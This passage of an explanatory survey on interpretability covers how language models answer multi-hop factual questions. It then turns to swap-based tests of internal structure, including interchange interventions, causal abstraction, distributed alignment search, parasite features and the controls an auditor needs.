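Replacing the outputs of all 70 selected heads in Llama with average values typically reduced the probability of the correct answer to between a fifth and an eighth of its original value. Replacing as many random heads from the same layers lowered it by about 5% at most. Doubling the selected heads' outputs on questions that Llama had answered correctly in English but not in another language corrected 37% to 52% of the answers, depending on the language, compared with about 10% for random heads.

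The heads clearly matter for two-hop questions, but the evidence that they carry the bridge is weaker. Kim and colleagues didn't check the 70 heads for the bridge. They checked only smaller, language-specific groups, and even then they examined the whole layer's activations and counted one success in several attempts as enough.

Comparing conditions also had little effect on the overall ranking of heads, which correlated at 0.96 with a ranking by two-hop importance alone. The main removal test used only two-hop questions, so it can't show whether the same heads are equally important for single facts. Patching in the heads' outputs from a question with a different bridge, as in the Gemma experiment, would be a more specific test.

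Kim and colleagues attribute the errors that amplification corrects to heads with too little weight. But the heads' outputs were about as strong when the answer was wrong as when it was right, so some of these errors may have another cause, such as outputs that point in the wrong direction.

### Training on invented facts

Researchers can rule out prior associations between real people and places by training a model from scratch on invented ones. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) did this with small GPT-2 networks in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. Their data covered 500 people and 20 relations, with questions of two to four hops, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" They trained the networks on every individual fact and many of the questions, then tested them on new combinations.

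The four-hop network answered these new questions almost perfectly. Linear probes could decode all the intermediate people at the last position of the question. The researchers then patched in activations from questions that differed in only one person along the chain. Changing the first person had its strongest effect in layer 1, changing the second mainly had an effect in layers 2 and 3, and the later people mattered in progressively deeper layers. These results are good evidence that, in this network, the intermediate facts are present and affect the answer, and that the steps occur in order.

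The network needed 20,000 training questions to learn two-hop inference, ten times as many for three hops, and a hundred times as many for four. When the researchers introduced easier questions first, four hops took only five times as many as two hops. 20,000 four-hop questions were also enough if the first two relations were always the same. The main obstacle therefore seems to be the number of possible combinations, not the number of facts in each chain.

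Yao and colleagues also prove that, if the network's attention doesn't depend on who the question is about, a network that solves $k$ hops for every possible set of relations needs at least

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

layers, where $p$ is the number of bits per activation, $d$ is the width of the network and $H$ is the number of heads per layer. They take this as a sign that layer-by-layer lookup may be unavoidable. But for a network of this size with 16-bit activations, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound doesn't even rule out solving four hops in one layer. The evidence for ordered steps comes from the patching experiment.

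### Knowing both facts and still failing

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer network on a large set of invented facts, but included only some of them in two-hop training questions. Whether the network could answer a new question depended on which of that question's facts had appeared in the two-hop training questions.

| First fact appeared in two-hop training | Second fact appeared in two-hop training | Result on new two-hop questions |
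|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Success |
| No | Yes | Success, but later in training |
| Yes | No | Failure |
| No | No | Failure |

The network had learned all the individual facts. Its lower layers also formed the bridge correctly, and its upper layers could use a bridge taken from a different fact. It failed because the upper layers couldn't apply the second relation to the bridge unless training had included that fact in a two-hop question.

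Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the network learns single facts. The lower layers look up the answer, so the upper layers only have to convert it into an output and never learn to look up the fact themselves. Consistent with this, a linear function closely predicted the final activations from the layer 5 activations on single-fact questions, but not on two-hop questions.

An auditor could therefore find that this network has learned both facts and that the bridge is decodable, yet see it fail every question in an entire class. These results are compatible with those of Yao and colleagues. Their test questions came from the same random pool as the training questions, so their networks had probably been trained on nearly every fact in each position it could occupy.

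The same explanation might apply to larger models. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but could succeed when one of the facts was real. If Zhang and colleagues are right, a real fact should help most when it comes second, because the model may already have learned to use it in combination with other facts. This could also partly explain why countries work so much better as bridges than years, since ordinary text often uses a country to identify its capital, language or leader.

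Running the same layers twice was one remedy that worked for Zhang and colleagues. The second pass can then look up the second fact using the layers that already store it. Subramani suspects that a looped design like this helps GPT-6 Astra, although Raschka calls the accounts of its architecture rumours in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*.

### Answers that appear before their bridges

If a model works through a chain one hop at a time, each bridge should appear in its activations before the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with real facts and up to four hops. They used questions that the model had answered correctly and for which it knew every fact. To decode an activation, they copied it into an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model's continuation named the entity. These are the average earliest layers at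 which Llama 3 did so, before filtering out noisy continuations:

| Hops | Bridges, decoded at the subject | Answer, decoded at the last word |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 and 7.4 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6, 5.6 and 4.1 | 4.2 |

For two hops, the bridge appears well before the answer, but for four hops, the answer appears before two of the three bridges. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't strictly follow the chain. They propose that its shallow layers recall many related facts at once, including some from late in the chain, and that attention in deeper layers selects the answer from them.

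The early answers are evidence against a strict sequence, but they may have a simpler explanation. Liu and colleagues chose questions by whether the model answered them correctly, which doesn't exclude direct associations between subject and answer. Such an association would make the answer decodable early even if the model used none of the bridges. The question's wording can also narrow the possible answers. If the answer must be a continent, for example, "Europe" is a good guess before the model has worked out anything else.

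The pattern is also less clear in GPT-J. In its unfiltered averages for four-hop questions, the answer appears around layer 9.5, after all three bridges, but only 42 questions qualified for this comparison.

### Which results conflict

The findings about order do not conflict at two hops. Liu and colleagues found no inversion there, and the Gemma experiment found heads that supply the country to later layers. For longer chains, Yao and colleagues found an orderly sequence and Liu and colleagues did not, but they studied very different networks. Yao and colleagues' network had trained only on invented facts and questions about them, so it had no real-world associations to use. Liu and colleagues' networks had trained on ordinary text, where a direct association may be easier to learn than a four-step lookup. The measures also differ, since Yao and colleagues changed the intermediate facts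 and measured the effect on the answer, while the evidence for inversion comes from when each entity became decodable.

A pretrained model may well use both a direct association and the intermediate fact on the same question. If "Canberra" gets some support directly from Sydney and some from Australia, the answer can be decodable early and still depend on the intermediate fact. This would explain why the Gemma results are compatible with Lin and colleagues' finding of direct associations behind correct two-hop answers in fine-tuned language models.

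The main disagreement is over how ordinary models answer real questions of three or more hops. If they follow the chain, replacing the first bridge should usually change the answer to the one the new bridge implies. If they mostly select from facts recalled in parallel, the original answer should often stay the same. Liu and colleagues intervened on their models by disrupting the subject with random noise. This shows where information about the subject matters, but not whether a particular bridge leads to a particular answer.

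## Testing the expected structure by swapping internal states

Adding noise to an internal state shows whether the model depends on the information stored there. Replacing the state with one from another input is more informative, because a hypothesis about the model's reasoning then predicts a specific new answer. This kind of patch is called an interchange intervention when researchers compare its result with that prediction. The binding-tag swaps and the experiment that replaced one country with another were both interchange interventions.

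### Adding three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three whole numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, each from 0 to 9. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $S = x + y$, stores the result at some location $L$, and then adds $z$. To test this, we run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and on a source input, (4, 5, 6). Then we run the base input again, but replace the activations at $L$ with those from the source run. If $L$ holds $S$, this replaces 1 + 2 = 3 with 4 + 5 = 9, and the network then adds the base input's third number and outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

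Other answers would suggest other explanations. If the answer is still 6, the network doesn't use $L$ or also stores the same information elsewhere. If it is 15, $L$ already holds the total. If it is 9, the swap moved only one of the three numbers. No mixture of the two inputs adds up to 40, so an answer like that suggests the swap put the network into a state it can't process properly.

However, this pair of inputs is a poor choice for a real test. Each source number is 3 higher than the corresponding base number, so 12 would also be the answer if $L$ held $x + z$ or $y + z$. A source of (2, 4, 7) gives a different answer for each of the three sums.

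| What $L$ holds | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| $x$ | 9 | 7 |
| $y$ | 9 | 8 |
| $z$ | 9 | 10 |
| $x + y$ | 12 | 9 |
| $x + z$ | 12 | 11 |
| $y + z$ | 12 | 12 |
| $x + y + z$ | 15 | 13 |

The 1,000 possible inputs give a million ordered pairs of base and source, and the hypothesis makes a prediction for each pair. Even if every prediction were correct, the network might still store $x$ and $y$ separately at $L$ and add them later. To rule that out, we would have to look for a part of $L$ that, when swapped, transfers $x$ but not $y$.

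### Causal abstraction and its score

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if matched interventions on the two always have matching effects. For the adder, this means that every swap of $S$, every swap of $z$ and every swap of both gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Real networks rarely achieve this, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps with the predicted result:

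$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s) \in P} \mathbb{1}\left[N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{S \leftarrow s}(b)\right]$$

Here $P$ is the set of tested pairs, $N_{L \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's answer for base $b$ with the state at $L$ taken from source $s$, and $A_{S \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's answer after the same swap.

A network can give only correct answers and still fall short of 100%. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe a network that computes "$a$ and $b$" from two activations:

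$$h_1 = 0.45a + 0.05b, \qquad h_2 = 0.05a + 0.5b$$

The model answers "true" if $h_1$ and $h_2$ add up to more than 1, which happens only when $a$ and $b$ are both 1. The hypothesis is that $h_1$ stands for $a$ and $h_2$ for $b$. If so, moving $h_1$ from the input (1, 0) into the input (0, 1) should produce "true", but the sum is only 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the model answers "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail this way, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 81.25%.

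That score is less impressive than it sounds. Three quarters of these swaps shouldn't change the answer, so a location with no effect on the answer would still score 75%. An IIA is hard to interpret without such a baseline.

The test can separate networks that differ in how well they generalise. In the 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and a simpler recurrent network, to decide whether one sentence implies another, using pairs such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The expected algorithm compares matching phrases first and then combines the results. Both models were over 99% accurate on their training examples, but on new ones BERT scored 88.5% and the recurrent network 46.3%. Swapping internal states showed that BERT had partly learned the expected structure, but gave no evidence of it in the recurrent network.

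### Searching for the variable

So far, each variable has had its own activations. Networks often spread a variable over many activations, each of which also helps to represent other variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with another network for "$a$ and $b$":

$$h_1 = 0.94a - 0.34b, \qquad h_2 = 0.34a + 0.94b$$

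This model rotates $a$ and $b$ by 20 degrees to get $h_1$ and $h_2$, and answers "true" if $h_1$ and $h_2$ add up to more than 1.8. Moving $h_1$ from (1, 1) into (0, 1) should produce "true", but the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the hypothesis seems to fail. If we instead undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate and rotate back, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true".

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. It replaces the base activations $h_b$ with

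$$\hat h = R^{-1}\left[(I - D)\,R\,h_b + D\,R\,h_s\right]$$

where $h_s$ are the source activations, $R$ is the rotation and $D$ selects the coordinates to swap. The network stays fixed. Training adjusts only $R$, until the network's answers after the swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible.

In one experiment, a small network received two pairs of objects and had to detect when the objects were equal in both pairs or in neither. DAS found locations for both intermediate comparisons, "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal", with an IIA of 100%. In another, a language model judged pairs of sentences that differed in one word. DAS again reached 100%, for a variable that records whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But this variable consisted of two parts, one for each word's identity. The model had stored both words but had not yet computed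 the relation between them. The variables in the first experiment did not split into object identities in this way, so that network had computed the relations.

### What a passed test covers

A swap test can check all five conditions for reasoning through concepts if the hypothesis includes them and the swaps are varied enough. The lamp example illustrates this.

| Condition | Swap | Result that would reveal a fault |
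|---|---|---|
| Use | "Left up" into a photograph with both switches down | The lamp stays dark |
| Content | The left switch's state from a photograph with only the right switch up into one with both down | The lamp lights, although the left switch is down in both |
| Rule | "Left up" into a photograph with only the right switch up | The lamp is dark if the expected rule is OR, or lit if it is XOR |
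| Binding | The links between colours and positions, when only the red switch works and one switch is up | The answer stays the same |
| Order | "No current" into a photograph with current and a sound bulb | The lamp stays lit |

The swap that tests the rule creates the combination missing from the training photographs, so an auditor can distinguish OR from XOR without finding a picture of two raised switches.

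Testing one variable at a time can still miss how variables interact. When the 2022 paper by Geiger and colleagues defines the test for a single variable, it first removes all the other intermediate variables from the algorithm, so the result can't confirm how they work together. Suppose the adder keeps backup copies $S_0$ and $z_0$ outside the locations we swap, and computes

$$S + z - (S - S_0)(z - z_0)$$

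On ordinary inputs, the copies match, so the last term is zero. It is also zero if we swap only $S$ or only $z$. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), those swaps correctly give 12 and 9. Swapping both should give 15, but the network gives 9 + 6 − 6 × 3 = −3. This adder is contrived, but its product term is the kind that single patches missed in the linear analysis by Kadu and colleagues. DAS would expose the term because it allows an experimenter to swap several variables at once, each from a different source.

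### Any algorithm fits if the map is flexible enough

DAS uses a rotation as its alignment map, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on the map, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, at least for swaps between states that inputs can produce. The proof needs five assumptions:

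- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Two different inputs never produce identical activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that the activations always identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can rewrite them as the algorithm's variables plus any other information it needs. After the swap, the map has to turn the result back into activations. By the third assumption, some activations produce the answer that the algorithm predicts, and the map can output those, in which case the map carries out the algorithm rather than the network.

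Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that the problem also arises in practice. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear maps fitted it with an IIA of 100% to language models with random weights. They also fitted it to trained models that were too small to do the task. The maps worked even though the theorem doesn't cover these models, which don't meet its fifth assumption.

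On the equality task, a non-linear map scored over 80% on an untrained network. In the trained network, the comparisons were easy to find with rotations in the first layers but not in the third, which looked like evidence of where the network stores them. With non-linear maps, this difference between layers disappeared.

Linear maps will miss any concept that a network encodes non-linearly, but the maps that could find it may also find variables that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, and flexible probes have the same problem.

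### Parasite features

Linear maps are not completely safe either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a thought experiment about a language model that matches verbs to their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". An added neuron is −1 when the subject is a man and +1 when it is a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything the model does.

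Suppose the model also has a direction for the number of the verb. Singular subjects have the value −0.5 on it, and any positive value makes the verb plural. "The man" is then at (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" at (1, −0.5). If the alignment map treats the diagonal between the two directions as a single variable, swapping this variable from "the woman" into "the man" adds 1 to both coordinates and gives (0, 0.5). The second coordinate is positive, so the model continues "the man" with "are".

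The model never uses the subject's gender to determine whether the verb is plural, yet the swap test indicates that it contains a variable that does this. The map transferred the gender difference from a neuron with no effect on the output to a direction that affects it. Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature.

In general, swapping one coordinate under an invertible linear map changes the activations to

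$$\hat h = h_b + \langle r,\, h_s - h_b \rangle\, w$$

The map reads the difference between source and base along $r$ and writes it along $w$. In a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same direction, so a parasite's direction must be a compromise between reading and writing, as the diagonal is. Other invertible linear maps only need $\langle r, w \rangle = 1$, so they can read gender precisely along one direction and change the verb as much as necessary along another. Sutter and colleagues prove that a parasite exists whenever one direction cleanly separates the inputs, another steers the output, and each group of inputs is compact enough along the first direction. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

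They then looked for parasites in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, this made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, whereas a rotation alone had a weaker effect. Checking the model's behaviour would have been enough to reject the hypothesis that gender controls the verb, because it implies that the model normally writes "the woman next to the counter are".

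The other main experiment is more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and one might expect it to have a variable for carrying the one. Swapping "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should then change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one that passed the test. Three further checks suggest that it is a parasite:

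- Sums with and without a carry differed along one direction, while moving along a perpendicular direction changed the answer. For a variable that the model does use, the number of a sentence's subject, the inputs already lay in the region that produces their own output.
- Deleting both coordinates lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%.
- The same method could make the carry change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9 instead of by 10, with a success rate of at least 96.6% each time.

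The last check is the most convincing, because no sensible method of addition carries a 7. The deletion result is weaker evidence, since models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. None of these results rules out a carry variable that the model encodes non-linearly.

Sutter and colleagues relate their finding to an earlier objection by Makelov and colleagues, who described "interpretability illusions" that also combine an unused direction with one that steers the output. Wu and colleagues had replied that a swap can change unused directions without being wrong. That reply doesn't apply to the parasite argument, which doesn't depend on whether the first direction is unused. For example, gender matters elsewhere in a language model, but the swap is still misleading if gender doesn't influence the verb's number.

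### States that the network never produces

A swapped state combines parts of two real states, and the result may be unlike anything the network produces on its own. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that swapping coordinates can produce points outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

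They also measured the divergence for DAS, for SAE reconstructions and for the averaged differences that Feng and Steinhardt used to switch binding tags. In all three cases, the altered states differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from one another. This doesn't invalidate the original findings. The difference is harmless for most purposes if it doesn't affect what the next layers compute.

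Altering an internal state is misleading when the new state produces the expected answer by an unnatural route. Grant and colleagues built a small network that classifies inputs as A or B, and tried to turn a B into an A by adding the average difference between the two classes' internal states. The answer changed to A, but for one of the two B inputs the change came entirely from a hidden unit that is inactive for every natural A and B. The experiment would seem to confirm a hypothesis about how the network recognises A, although natural A inputs never use that route.

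The altered state can also have unexpected effects later. In an extension of the same example, the answer was A in some contexts but became a third class, C, in others, even though the context alone was too weak to produce C. An experimenter who tested only the first kind of context would have missed the change to C.

Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far swapped states diverge and repeating the swaps in different contexts. They also add a term to DAS training that pulls each swapped state towards the average of natural states with the same values for the algorithm's variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this term reduced the divergence without lowering the IIA. In a synthetic task, training with only a version of this term made the learned alignment work better on classes not used in training. They acknowledge that a smaller divergence makes hidden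 routes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

Avoiding all unfamiliar states would be a mistake. To distinguish OR from XOR in the lamp model, we had to create a combination of switches that the training photographs lacked, so the most useful swap is also the one most likely to produce an unnatural state. If the auditor can obtain a photograph of two raised switches, comparing the state it produces with the swapped state would help. The swap is much more credible if the two states are similar and lead to the same answer.

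### Restricting the map and testing on new cases

The obvious reply to the first objection is to allow only simple maps. In the 2025 experiments, Sutter and colleagues followed a language model with 410 million parameters through training. The model began to learn the sentence task only after about 3,000 steps. An eight-layer non-linear map achieved a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training, whereas a linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, as it should in a good test. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify their intuition in favour of linear maps, and even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model it was supposed to explain.

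Testing on new inputs is another safeguard. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from a limited sample or that it will work on other inputs. The non-linear maps failed when the test sentences contained different names from the sentences used to fit them, which shows that they had partly memorised the names.

Testing on new inputs doesn't reliably expose parasites, however. In another test on Llama, Sutter and colleagues fitted a map that used the topic of a review, food or entertainment, to control whether the model called its sentiment positive or negative. The map also worked on nouns and adjectives that weren't used to fit it, making the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other one. If the model reliably separates food from entertainment, a map that exploits the separation will keep working on new inputs. The auditor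 therefore also needs to test new kinds of intervention, such as swapping two variables after fitting the map to swaps of one.

Choosing a location also requires separate data. DAS usually has to try many layers and positions, and the best of many scores is likely to be partly luck. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) use one set of input pairs to propose locations, a second to choose among them and a third for the final score. They first look for places where swaps change the output in the same way as swaps in the algorithm. This made DAS about 20 times faster on a multiple-choice task with almost the same accuracy. They state that a high IIA supports a match only on the pairs tested and doesn't by itself establish a causal abstraction.

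A concept often occupies a block of several activations or features, and two training runs may arrange the inside of that block differently. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (October 2026), Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger prove that an algorithm that fits one arrangement is guaranteed to fit another if the change only rewrites each block internally, without losing information, and moves coordinates to new positions. Any other change breaks at least one possible match between blocks and concepts, though a particular match may survive.

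For example, suppose one network has a feature for each of two switches, and another has the features "exactly one switch is up" and "the right switch is up". Both pairs contain the same information. In the first network, an experimenter can put the left switch down by setting its feature to 0. In the second, the experimenter must set "exactly one switch is up" to the current value of "the right switch is up", so no fixed value works in every case. The theorem is therefore a reason to swap whole blocks and to avoid interpreting the coordinates inside them. It assumes that the blocks already match concepts, so it can't be used to distinguish a genuine variable from a parasitic one.

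### Comparing rival algorithms

A high IIA is more convincing if reasonable alternative algorithms do worse. Sutter and colleagues compared three algorithms for the equality task. One computes both comparisons, one computes only the first and leaves the rest to the final step, and one copies the first object. With a non-linear map, the first two reached almost perfect IIA, while the third stayed around 50%. The researchers attribute even this failure to a map that wasn't powerful enough.

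The first two algorithms can both fit because the second is a less detailed version of the first. Comparing algorithms is informative only if they predict different answers for some swaps. For example, the adder could compute $x + y$ first or $y + z$ first, and a swap from the source (2, 4, 7) gives 9 under one algorithm and 12 under the other.

It is hard to think of good rivals for complicated tasks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to check whether two networks use the same algorithm without knowing what it is. The method creates variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the task. If the networks share an algorithm, each network's activations should be about as similar to those of the other network's variants as to those of its own.

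They tested this on networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. The method distinguished the six algorithms, and networks that sorted resembled one another far more (0.43 on average, where 1 means indistinguishable) than they resembled networks that counted (0.01). This suggests that, as a control for swap tests, auditors could build networks known to follow each rival algorithm and check which ones the audited network resembles. As with Clock and Pizza, the verdict depends on how much detail two algorithms must share to count as the same.

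### Training the structure in

Developers can train a network to have the expected structure instead of searching for it in a finished network. In interchange intervention training, they decide beforehand which activations will stand for which variable, so there is no flexible map to exploit. During training, they swap those activations between inputs and teach the network to give the answer that the algorithm predicts.

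Geiger and colleagues (2022) prove that if the training error on all swaps is zero, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In the example with $h_1 = 0.45a + 0.05b$, a single training step raised the IIA from 81.25% to 100%. One of their larger tests used pictures of four handwritten digits, in which the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. A 2 selects the top-right digit and a 5 selects the bottom-left one. If training swaps the state for a 2 with the state for a 5, the network has to learn to report a different digit from the same picture. On this and two language tasks, networks trained with swaps generalised better and matched the algorithm more closely than networks given ordinary multi-task training or extra training data.

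The guarantee is weaker in practice, because the error is rarely zero and training can't include every pair of inputs. If developers swap only one variable at a time, the network may still combine the variables incorrectly, as the adder with the backup copies would. The method also changes the network, so it can't show how an existing one works. But for a new system, it is probably the most direct way to get the expected structure. Developers can check the result with swaps not used in training.

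### What a compositional explanation must satisfy

A swap test checks the variables in an explanation, but an explanation also describes the parts that compute them. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose conditions for the explanation as a whole. It must assign a description to each part of the model, and the description based on the model's structure must agree with the one based on what the part does. The explanation must also be detailed enough for someone to rebuild each part from its description:

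$$d\big(f,\ \text{rebuild}(\text{describe}(f))\big) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every part } f$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two functions and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. For the adder, "adds the first two numbers" passes, but "performs a calculation" doesn't, because nobody could rebuild the part from it. Among the explanations that meet this standard, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest.

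This standard is stricter than a high IIA. If the map counts as part of the description, as it probably should, a non-linear map that works on a random network would make the explanation very long. The condition for each part would also rule out an explanation that gets the final answer right only because its errors cancel. Gauderis and colleagues say that rebuilding each part necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole, but this follows only if the match is exact. With a tolerance, small errors in early parts can grow in later ones, so the auditor still has to test the parts together. The result also depends on the inputs used to measure $d$, because the adder with the backup copies is indistinguishable from a sound one on ordinary inputs.

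### Controls for a credible test

No score is high enough to make the following controls unnecessary:

- **The hypothesis:** the algorithm, its variables and the predicted answers, along with a check that the model's ordinary answers agree with the algorithm.
- **The search:** the kind of alignment map, the number of locations tried, and separate data for fitting, choosing and testing.
- **Baselines:** the IIA for a location with no effect, for random directions and for an untrained copy of the network with the same map. Swaps that should change the answer need a separate score from those that shouldn't.
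- **New cases:** results for unseen names or objects, for different contexts, and for joint swaps with a separate source for each variable.
- **Rivals:** the IIA of other plausible algorithms on swaps for which they predict different answers.
- **Natural use:** whether the direction that separates the inputs also changes the output, and whether the model gets worse at the task without it.
- **Divergence:** how far the swapped states are from natural ones, and whether they activate units that are otherwise silent.
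- **An impossible variable:** the IIA when the same method looks for something the model shouldn't contain, such as a carry of 7.

An auditor with time for only one extra experiment should probably test the impossible variable. This requires little more than changing the target answers and refitting the map, and it can expose both an overly flexible map and a parasite. If the method finds the carry of 7 as easily as the ordinary carry, then finding the ordinary carry is very weak evidence of how the model adds.
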